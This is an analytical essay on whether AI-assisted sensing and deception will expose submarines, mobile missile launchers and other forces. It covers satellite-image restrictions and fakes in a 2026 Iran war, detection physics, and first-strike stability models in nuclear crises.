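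Many analysts expect AI to make forces easier to find. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that sensors everywhere and better data analysis could expose even submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has made one of the most developed arguments against this view.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that an army hiding its forces has better data than the opponent looking for them. The army can record its own vehicles repeatedly with its own radar. It can train one program to produce fake radar signatures and another to detect them, so that each improves against the other. The opponent has to learn what the real vehicles look like from noisy and incomplete data, some of which the army may have faked. Geist and Blumenthal call software that plans deception in this way a "fog of war machine". It could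 also leave an opponent unsure what was there without producing convincing fakes, by presenting a mixture of decoys, real equipment and radio signals that made no sense to people or software.

Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, adds two theoretical reasons why more sensors may not solve the problem, and Lin (2025) explains them in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. One is that a searcher who suspects some reports are false needs a theory of which ones to ignore, and more reports of doubtful quality can't supply it.

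The other is that combining data can require an impossible amount of computing. Suppose a searcher has pictures of the same ten identical vehicles taken at different times and wants to match each vehicle across the pictures. With two pictures, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the vehicles (10!), but fast methods can find the best match without trying them all. With three, there are about 13 trillion ways, and the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of vehicles grows.

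This second argument is weaker than it may sound. As Lin points out, it concerns the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Approximate answers also tend to take far less computing, and an attacker who wants to destroy most of a tank brigade can accept some mistakes. The argument about unreliable data is stronger because it holds no matter how fast the computer is. If a decoy looks exactly like a vehicle to every available sensor, no analysis of that data can tell them apart.

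Lin also finds it absurd to assume that a state would do nothing while an opponent learned to find its nuclear forces. Air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying low, and Lin expects states to respond similarly to AI. This argument is persuasive, but less so when the opponent's search method is secret. The Soviet Union, for example, could hardly have tested defences against the American method of tracking its submarines before learning of it.

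### RAND's 2026 study of hiding and finding

Geist's view also appears in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND study by Burdette and colleagues. It examines hiding versus finding and three other contests, such as quantity versus quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Burdette and colleagues expect battlefield uncertainty to survive AI and think it could increase.

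They argue that AI could organise deception on a scale that human planners never managed. Famous deceptions of the Second World War often depended on talented amateurs. Software could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite was overhead. It could also reveal some real forces when that would add to the opponent's confusion. The searcher would face the two limits that Geist describes, and even a superintelligent AI couldn't analyse information it didn't have.

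The hider gets this advantage only if it can afford many decoys and prepares the deception in advance. Burdette and colleagues therefore advise the American military to invest in deception. They call their assessment preliminary, and their case for hiding relies largely on theory and history. The study is also not independent support for Geist, who is one of its seven authors.

### Withholding satellite images

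A government that can't hide its bases from satellites can try to keep the pictures from its enemies. *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that after the war with Iran began, the American company Planet delayed its Middle East images by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April the company told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, starting with images from 9 March. Planet said the US government had asked all providers to do this, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). It would still release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest.

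Vantor said the government had not contacted it. It was applying its own limits on who could order or buy pictures of places where American and allied forces were operating. Both companies had reason to cooperate, because the US government is their largest customer. Defence and intelligence contracts bring in up to 59% of some operators' revenue, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026).

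Critics said the limits on satellite images hid the effects of the war. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. Journalists used satellite pictures and videos to show that an American missile was probably responsible, and a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said that even a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts as events unfolded.

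In November Ollie Ballinger, an open-source analyst, and Zach Toombs, a journalist, repeated the charge in a New York Times opinion piece, saying that early images had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had admitted. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help people assess harm to civilians, as Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) presents concealment as the purpose. The published evidence shows that the restrictions made damage harder to see, but it doesn't establish why the government asked for them. Officials and members of Congress had also worried that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets.

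A 96-hour delay already makes an image useless for finding a truck that moves every six hours. A longer delay can still deny an attacker useful information, such as which buildings survived the last strike, but journalists want that information too.

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked. He said competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The deadly July strike on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base supports his view, since American officials said Iran had obtained its pictures from Chinese sources. The restrictions may have delayed Iran or made it spend more, but no public evidence shows that they prevented an attack.

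Journalists have less money than a government and no allies with spy satellites, but they also turned to European and Asian suppliers and to free archives. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery, though access was still partial in November.

### Fake satellite images

Fake pictures spread while real ones were scarce. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined several in March. One supposedly showed burning oil fields in Qatar but still carried the watermark of Google's Gemini, the AI model that had made or altered it. Another, from an account impersonating the Chinese company MizarVision, was a real view of a refinery with duplicated smoke plumes added.

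The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before and after" pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar destroyed by Iran. The first was a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, and the second was an AI-generated version with damage added. The post received more than 950,000 views. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic images showed damage there, which made the fake harder to recognise.

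None of these pictures would have fooled a military that could photograph the site itself. They are more dangerous to governments without satellites and to software that collects open data automatically. If 50 accounts post the same fake, a poorly designed system may count it as 50 independent reports. Fakes also give a government an excuse to dismiss genuine pictures of its mistakes.

### Where hiding still works

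Searchers have a clear advantage against large fixed bases like those that Iran struck. An army gathering for an invasion is also hard to hide, as the Russian build-up around Ukraine showed. Decoys can make the army look larger or suggest the wrong direction of attack, but they can't hide it.

Surface ships are easier to follow near coasts and in straits than in the open ocean. Torres and Gray note that open data cover the high seas poorly, and that civilian ships, whose crews report much of what happens at sea, would avoid a war zone. Reports that Iran got better at following ships in the Strait of Hormuz fit this pattern. Jing'an's unconfirmed boast about finding American warships is much weaker evidence about the open ocean.

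A government trying to hide a decision, such as the timing of the Venezuela raid, keeps the advantage because it can easily plant false clues and postpone its choice until the last moment.

Vehicles scattered across open country are the hardest case to judge. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Serbian forces used dummy tanks and hid real ones from NATO aircraft. American officials first claimed that about 120 tanks had been destroyed. A US Air Force survey reportedly found only 14 wrecks, though NATO disputed that count as too low. Cheap decoys and good cover gave Serbian forces an advantage, but NATO had far fewer sensors than a major power has today and no software that could search every image. The Chinese exercise suggests that decoys can still fool AI-assisted targeting, while the RAND experiments suggest that painting patterns on vehicles is a poor substitute for decoys.

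## Whether nuclear submarines and mobile missiles can still hide

Better sensors can transform a conventional war long before they make a nuclear first strike safe. Destroying half of Serbia's tanks would have been a success for NATO, but a nuclear attacker that destroys nine of an opponent's ten missiles may still lose a city to the remaining one.

Missile submarines and mobile launchers, the trucks that carry missiles, are the nuclear forces that depend most on hiding. Missiles in silos can't hide, so their owners rely on thick concrete, large numbers, or firing them before an attack lands.

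### What a disarming strike must achieve

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the other side unable to retaliate. The attacker has to find nearly every weapon, keep track of those it has found while looking for the rest, and destroy them all at almost the same moment. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two other ways to prevent retaliation on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risks. An attacker could disable the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive. An attacker would probably combine all three.

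An attacker has to strike quickly because the victim may launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. If the victim detects it and fires in time, the attacker will hit empty launchers, even if it knew where every one was. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a submarine could fire missiles on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in only ten minutes. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but could use flaws discovered by AI to delay the system or make its operators doubt it.

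As the example of the 20 missile trucks showed, a larger force is harder to find in full. If an attacker has a 90% chance of locating each of 10 launchers, it misses one on average and finds all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance per launcher, it finds all ten 90% of the time. But against 100 launchers, an attacker with the same 99% chance still misses one on average and finds them all only 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, it would need about a 99.95% chance of locating each one.

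After finding a launcher, an attacker must also keep track of it and destroy it. If each of these three steps has a 95% chance of success, the attacker destroys any given launcher about 86% of the time, but all the launchers in a group of ten only 21% of the time.

Missile defence makes the attacker's task much easier. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has a 37% chance of destroying them all. If its missile defence could stop everything fired by up to three surviving launchers, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to 98%. Such a defence could make a first strike look attractive even if it would be useless against a full attack.

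Like the truck example, these figures assume that the attacker's chance of finding each launcher is independent of whether it finds the others. But if all ten launchers hide in the same way, a new detection method might have a 90% chance of exposing all of them and a 10% chance of exposing none. One launcher would still escape on average, but the attacker would find all ten 90% of the time instead of 35%.

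States can protect themselves against a single breakthrough in detection by hiding weapons in different ways. If breakthroughs against submarines and truck-mounted missiles each have an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1%. AI weakens that protection if it speeds up all sensing research at once, because the two breakthroughs would be more likely to happen together.

### Why submarines are hard to find

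Seawater blocks radar and most radio signals within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly with sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't give the searcher away, but it has to pick out a very quiet submarine from the noise of waves, ships and animals. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently because neither had detected the other.

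The base-rate problem is worse at sea than on land. Stefanick explains that searching a large area of ocean involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If a system makes a million such decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times, it raises 240 false alarms a day.

The size of the ocean adds to the difficulty. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of 10 million square kilometres, and each searching vessel covers 400 square kilometres an hour. One vessel would need almost three years to cover the area once, and 100 vessels would need about ten days. Even then, the submarine may have moved into water that they had already searched. If everyone moves at random, the chance of having found it after time *t* is

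1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time needed to cover the area once. That gives 63% after ten days and 95% after a month. With ten submarines at sea, the chance of having found all of them in a month is about 60%, and the searchers would have to keep following each one from the day they found it.

### What new sensors can add

Sanchez (2026), in the *International Security* article *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose missile submarines. Sanchez concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. An earlier talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, outlined the reasons. Some of the technologies don't address the limits searchers face today, and others would need advances far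 beyond anything that now looks plausible.

Quantum sensors can measure magnetic fields very precisely, and a submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's field. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect it only about 2.2 times as far away. If the old sensor could detect a submarine at 500 metres, the new one could detect it at about 1,100 metres, which is still tiny compared with an ocean. The new sensor would also pick up more of the natural variation in the Earth's field.

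Advanced acoustic sensors have a similar problem. The ocean is noisy, and a more sensitive underwater microphone picks up more of the noise along with the submarine.

Sanchez lists satellites and lasers among the detection methods that would need implausible advances. Satellite radar can't penetrate seawater, but a moving submarine can disturb the surface above it. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect these disturbances in certain conditions, but knows of no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for a submarine moving slowly at great depth, as missile submarines do on patrol.

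A laser can reach some way into the water, but its light fades quickly. If the light lost half its strength every 20 metres, a beam aimed at a submarine 100 metres down would travel 200 metres there and back and return about a thousandth as strong. From 200 metres down, it would return about a millionth as strong. Making the laser a thousand times as powerful would add only 100 metres of depth, and cloud would still block a satellite's beam.

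AI helps passive sonar because a submarine's pumps and propeller make faint, regular sounds that software can learn to separate from the noise. This reduces false alarms, so an operator can listen for weaker signals. But software can use only the information in a recording. In the simplest case, the strength of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a sound a quarter as strong would double the detection range. The month-long search in the example above would then take about half as long. A new submarine that made a quarter as much noise would cancel the gain.

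This is why Sanchez calls the likely gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Stefanick goes further, noting that passive sonar's detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier. But Sanchez had to judge AI by unclassified research, and a navy with a much better method would keep it secret, as the United States did when it learned to follow Soviet submarines.

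A recent American test fits the pattern of gradual improvement. In July 2026 helicopters near Hawaii dropped floating microphones that fed sound to SensorMAX, an AI system from the arms company Lockheed Martin. The company said that crews could follow up to eight microphones at once, twice as many as before, and that operators could retrain the system on a new sound in less than five minutes (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). These are the manufacturer's own figures. They concern how much sound a crew can handle and don't show that the system can detect a quiet submarine from farther away.

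### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Other researchers expect submarines to lose much of their protection. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University's National Security College, concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and that attempts to counter the new detection methods might fail. The forecast depends on many sciences improving together over three decades, so it is harder to check than Sanchez's sensor-by-sensor argument, but it also allows for inventions that nobody can yet assess.

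David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, thinks AI could locate submarines in the 2030s by combining signals from many ships, aircraft and drones. Asia Times reported a bolder claim from Chinese articles that such a network could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out that this would require many connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

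China is trying to build such a network. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a commission of the US Congress in February that the plan has five layers. Cables would connect sensors on the seabed, and buoys would relay their data. Ships and aircraft would watch from above, with satellites above them, and an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine the data from all of them. Much of this is still research and prototypes, and Horowitz doubts that AI will make whole oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult.

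Horowitz is more worried about the waters near China, such as the Taiwan Strait, where the distances are short and China can lay cables from its own coast. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would have to enter those waters to help defend Taiwan. American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away, so a Chinese network that works well in the strait would do little to weaken American nuclear retaliation.

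Underwater drones could extend a network's reach, but Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits how far and fast they can travel and how much they can communicate. A drone that crosses the Pacific uses much of its energy on the way. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Jones and David Victor, concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute told O'Connor that the seabed would become more transparent as navies deploy more drones. The two views are compatible, because a fleet of drones could watch a strait or the approaches to a port without covering an ocean.

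Stefanick argues that the same technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. A navy can install and repair sensors more easily near its own coast than near an opponent's. Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home, could use sensors, mines and drones to detect American submarines hunting them. Stefanick expects the missile submarines of all three countries to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

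These forecasts assume that research continues at roughly its usual speed. Pruet and colleagues describe a world in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, giving navies a century's worth of new science by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

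Pruet and colleagues offer this scenario as an illustration, not a prediction. It leaves out the time engineers would need to test sensors at sea, build them in large numbers and install them, and the help that faster research would give submarine designers. Still, if sensing research did speed up tenfold, a reassuring forecast that was right about the next 30 years of work would cover only three calendar years. Sanchez's physical arguments would hold up better than the dates, because no amount of research changes how quickly a magnetic field weakens with distance, though they would not rule out a method nobody has thought of.

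### Missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers lack the ocean's protection. Radar satellites can see a truck, which usually has to keep to roads that its enemies have mapped.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear submarines and mobile missiles are becoming vulnerable. They argued that concrete silos gave less protection against more accurate missiles, and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. They modelled radar satellites and drones watching North Korea and found that a fairly small number could cover most of its roads. Accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads. Pimpale cites their work for the claim that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

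In their 2015 paper *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green found evidence that American intelligence agencies had made more progress against Soviet mobile missiles late in the Cold War than most scholars assumed. The agencies had combined satellites, intercepted communications and other sources, and studied the missile units' habits for years.

The usual counterexample is the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft carried out nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile missiles and related targets, yet a later US Air Force survey found no proof that the strikes had destroyed a single mobile launcher. But the hunt was largely improvised, so it is weak evidence of how well a great power could find mobile missiles after years of preparation.

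Even good images go out of date before a missile lands. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to find a truck in an image and the missile needs another 30 to arrive. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 33 kilometres of where it was photographed. If each warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs more than 120 warheads to cover that area.

Software that finds the truck in one minute reduces that to about 47 warheads per truck, but attacking 100 trucks would still take nearly 5,000, more than any state has ready to use. If the attacker also has missiles that arrive in ten minutes, it needs only about six warheads per truck, or 600 in all. AI is therefore much more dangerous to mobile launchers when an opponent also has fast missiles close by. An attacker would need fewer still if it could watch each truck continuously and correct the missile's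 course in flight, or if it caught the trucks parked at their base.

Critics of the vulnerability argument reply that the results for North Korea don't carry over to larger states. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia more than 140 times. Drones can watch some of North Korea from outside its airspace, but they would have to get past strong air defences to see the interior of China. In a 2016 article on American nuclear strategy towards China, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter doubted that the United States could keep the ability to destroy most of China's forces, because China could respond with more missiles and countermeasures. These might include tunnels, decoys and jamming satellites.

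Long and Green's argument is less affected by size, because an attacker that knows a unit's routine doesn't need to search the whole country.

### Whether an AI lead could end assured retaliation

Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s, mainly by making the equipment it requires cheap enough to build on the necessary scale. AI could do most of the design, paperwork and testing that make military equipment expensive, and cut its cost by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford dense networks of satellites to find submarines and missile trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop the missiles that survived. A state without comparable AI would have to pay the old prices for its defences.

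The tenfold saving is possible, but Pimpale's evidence doesn't establish it. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Even if AI eliminated all of that, making and launching their products would still cost 31% to 51% of what the companies spent before. To reach a tenth, these costs would also have to fall by two-thirds or more. Pimpale argues that some manufacturing costs would fall, because part of the price of bought components pays for their makers' research. A device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

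The plan for finding submarines is the weakest part of Pimpale's argument. It relies on radar satellites that detect wakes and lasers that reach 200 metres down, the methods Sanchez and Stefanick consider least promising for finding submarines that move slowly at depth. Cheaper satellites allow more frequent observation, but that doesn't help if the submarine leaves no trace the sensor can detect. Drones that follow submarines from port are a more serious threat, but they would have to stay close for months without losing the submarine, running out of power or being caught by its escorts.

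The feasibility of missile defense depends heavily on the price of interceptors. Pimpale's example compares one missile that costs $1 million with one interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000. But most interceptors in orbit are in the wrong place when a missile takes off, so a defender needs many for each missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million.

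The same 1,600 interceptors could stop a single missile launched from almost anywhere, so an attacker that expected only one missile to survive might find them worth buying. A surviving submarine is much harder to counter because it can fire many missiles from one place. Against 16 missiles, the attacker would need at least 25,600 interceptors, costing about $2.6 billion at Pimpale's lower price, which a great power could easily afford, and $256 billion at the higher one. The essay adds that missiles that climb faster than the Hwasong-18 would require many times more interceptors.

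Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are much more sceptical. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepts that AI might combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to find submarines that people would miss. But he says that watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could sabotage sensors, jam them or fool them by playing recordings of submarines underwater. The attacker would also need to find every submarine at once, since each can carry up to 200 warheads.

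Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president would have reason to doubt it, because such a claim is very hard to test. Being 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of its targets requires about 300 trials in a row without a miss. An attacker can test the system on its own submarines, but these may sound different from the enemy's, and it can't check the system's guess about an enemy submarine unless it has another way to find that submarine. The attacker also may not know how many launchers the enemy has. If it has found 100 and the enemy has 102, the enemy could still retaliate with the other two, even if the system is correct about the 100.

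Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument relies on the other side having time to respond, and both say that a very rapid jump in AI capabilities could change this. Winter-Levy also acknowledges that a breakthrough might leave one side's forces temporarily vulnerable, as when the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines. Even then, the United States would also have had to deal with Soviet bombers and land-based missiles if it attacked.

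The sceptics have the better argument as long as rivals' AI improves at a similar pace, because the hider can respond and can still deter an attack if only a few of its weapons would survive. If one state pulled years ahead, the hider's responses could come too late. Nobody has shown that such a lead would overcome the physical limits on finding submarines, but it could plausibly expose mobile launchers and make large missile defences affordable. It would therefore threaten states that depend on a few mobile launchers sooner than states with quiet submarines in the open ocean.

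### Whose forces are most exposed

North Korea is probably the most exposed nuclear state. It has few warheads, a small territory and no proven missile submarine force, and its main opponent has the world's best sensors. The forum essay also ranks small nuclear powers as the easiest to disarm.

China's missile submarines stay fairly close to home, partly because they are easier to detect than American ones and would have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean. But China's are getting quieter, and a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. China also has mobile launchers spread over a huge country. According to the essay, China is the hardest rival for the United States to disarm, despite having only about 600 warheads, because its own AI industry would help it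 keep up.

Russia has a much larger arsenal than China, spread across silos, trucks, bombers and submarines, and its newest submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. The United States had about 50 attack submarines to hunt them with in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. With present technology, Russia's ability to retaliate looks more secure than China's. The essay reverses that order for the long run, because Russia has almost no capacity to compete in AI. That judgement concerns a future in which AI transforms whole economies, so it has little bearing on the next few years.

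The United States has the least to fear. Its missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean directly from its coasts. It depends heavily on these submarines because it has no mobile launchers on land, but an attacker would also have to destroy its bombers and silos.

Britain's submarines are also very hard to find, but they carry all its nuclear weapons, and usually only one is on patrol. If an enemy has a 1% chance of being able to find and sink that submarine, Britain has a 1% chance of losing its whole ability to retaliate. A second submarine on patrol would reduce that chance to 0.01% if the risks to the two were independent, but would barely reduce it if the enemy had learned to find every submarine of that type.

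## How the fear of being found affects a nuclear crisis

Britain's government can't check directly whether an enemy has learned to find its submarines. In a crisis it would have to guess, and so would any other state that relies on hidden nuclear weapons. A state that wrongly believed its weapons were safe could lose them in a surprise attack, while one that wrongly believed they were exposed might take precautions that frightened the enemy into attacking.

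### How two sides that want peace can scare each other into war

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether fear alone could produce a war that neither side wanted. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, illustrates the problem with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot for fear that the homeowner is about to. The homeowner can guess this and so has a reason to shoot first, which the burglar can also guess.

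In Schelling's numerical model, a small fear of attack on each side didn't grow with every round of guessing about what the other would do. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and a war in which both attack at once at 0. Both also know there is some chance that the other will attack for no good reason, perhaps through madness or an accident. If that chance is 20%, waiting is worth 0.7 on average and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 50% the two choices are equally good, and above 50% attacking is better.

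Two calculating opponents who know the odds will therefore both attack if the chance is above 50% for even one side. If it is below 50% for both, neither attacks, because each can see that the other has no reason to, and worrying about the other's worries doesn't create a reason.

Fear can still grow step by step if people act out of nervousness. The burglar sees the homeowner's hand shaking and becomes more likely to shoot, which frightens the homeowner further. Schelling found that warning systems can have the same effect even when everyone is calm. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. A state that fears an attack makes its system more sensitive and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

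Suppose a warning system has a 0.1% chance of producing a serious false alarm during a crisis on a cautious setting, and a 2% chance on a sensitive one. If both sides switch from the cautious setting to the sensitive one, the chance of at least one such alarm rises from 0.2% to about 4%. Each side has protected itself against a surprise attack, but both now face a greater risk of war by mistake.

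These dangers grow when a state's weapons are easy to find. The state has more to lose by missing a real attack, so it has more reason to accept a higher risk of false alarms. Its opponent also has more to gain from a surprise attack, so it takes less fear to make attacking seem sensible.

### When striking first seems to pay

A simple model shows how far that level can fall. It compares the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting, as Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, did for American and Soviet nuclear forces. Let *A* be what a state loses if it strikes first, *B* what it loses if the other side strikes first, and *q* the chance that the other side will strike if the state waits. Waiting costs *q* × *B* on average, so striking first pays when

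*q* > *A*/*B*

If *A* is 80 and *B* is 100, the threshold is 0.8, so striking first makes sense only if the state thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. The threshold is this high because many of the opponent's weapons would survive a first strike and retaliate, which makes striking first nearly as bad as being struck. If better targeting lets the state destroy most of those weapons, *A* might fall to 30 and the threshold to 0.3.

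Now suppose that only one of two rivals, Red, gains this ability. Red's threshold is 0.3, and Blue's is still 0.8. During a crisis, Red puts the chance of a Blue attack at 0.35, so it prepares to strike. If Blue realises this, it will think a Red attack is almost certain, which takes it past its threshold. Blue then has a reason to strike first, although it can't find Red's weapons and would suffer terribly. If both thresholds had stayed at 0.8, Red's estimate of 0.35 would not have led it to prepare a strike, and Blue would not have had this reason to attack.

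The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows *q*, and a leader could hardly tell a 25% chance of attack from a 35% one, even though they lead to opposite decisions in this example. *A* includes only the striker's own losses, not the millions of people its attack would kill. Leaders may also find it much harder to start a nuclear war that might never have happened than to risk suffering one.

The model's only choices are to strike or wait, but a real government can also negotiate, back down or hide its weapons better. These actions change *q*, which is fixed in the model. Waiting can also be harmful even if no attack comes. If Red is losing a conventional war and counts that defeat as a loss of 20, striking first is the better choice when 30 is less than 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so the threshold for *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.125.

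The model also leaves out time pressure. Geist and Lohn (2018) note in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that an opportunity to destroy mobile launchers might last only minutes, so an attacker who thought it had one would have little time to check whether it was real.

For these reasons the model can't predict when a state would attack. But it does show why leaders might act on a moderate risk of attack when one side's force isn't well hidden, even if they would ignore the same risk when both forces were well hidden.

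### What an exposed state may do

A state that fears its nuclear forces could be found can protect its ability to retaliate in several ways, but most of the quick ones look like preparations for an attack.

Fear of being found can lead a state to send missile trucks out of their garrisons and extra submarines to sea. Its opponent would expect to see the same movements before a first strike, and may also think that its best chance to attack is about to disappear. Suppose Red would suffer losses of 30 if it struck while Blue's trucks were parked and 80 if it struck after they scattered. If Red sees the first trucks leaving and puts the chance of a Blue attack at 50%, it has a reason to strike before the rest get away, but once they have gone it has a reason to wait. Dispersal is therefore safest when it is routine, because the opponent expects it.

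A state that fears its forces will be found can also put them on higher alert, but not for long. Schelling described bombers that take off to avoid being caught on the ground. The opponent may wait until their fuel is low and their pilots are tired. The alerted state knows this, so it may feel pressure to attack while its bombers are still in the air. Schelling advised designing alerts that are less intense but last longer, and using the extra days for urgent talks on measures that would let both sides stand down.

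A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may let military commanders fire nuclear weapons without a further order. According to most accounts, the Soviet Union prepared for this with a system called Perimeter. If the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Delegation makes killing a country's leaders less useful, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. If 20 commanders each have a 0.5% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will.

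A state may also decide to launch on warning, but a false warning could then lead it to launch. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack.

Russia's choices suggest that fear of exposure can push a state toward weapons it has reason to launch early. Geist and Lohn write that around 2000 Moscow believed it could rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. When Russian leaders began to worry that the United States could find the mobile missiles, they invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Its silos would probably not survive an attack without active defences, which gives Moscow a strong incentive to launch early. The Sarmat is also large and carries several warheads, so it looks to an opponent like a first-strike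 weapon.

Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn think Moscow probably saw it as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. The case is limited evidence about AI, because American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons also worried Moscow.

Building more weapons is slower, and it can make both sides safer. Schelling imagined an attacker whose missiles each have a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's, and a defender who needs 100 missiles to survive. To leave fewer than that, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if the defender has 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800. The attacker's force has to grow much faster than the defender's. But an opponent who sees a rival add 200 missiles can't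 be sure that they are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt they could retaliate to take more risks with AI as well. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to automate parts of their warning and launch systems because they fear losing their weapons before anyone can order a launch. A state with secure submarines can take longer over such decisions. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, acknowledges that there is very little evidence so far. The argument is still plausible, and it implies that exposing a weak nuclear state's forces could make its warning and launch systems less reliable just when its leaders were most afraid.

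### Why false beliefs about AI can be dangerous

A government could react in any of these ways even if its opponent can't find the weapons. The physical limits on detecting submarines may hold for decades, but a government that doubts they will may still send its forces out or shorten the time it takes to launch.

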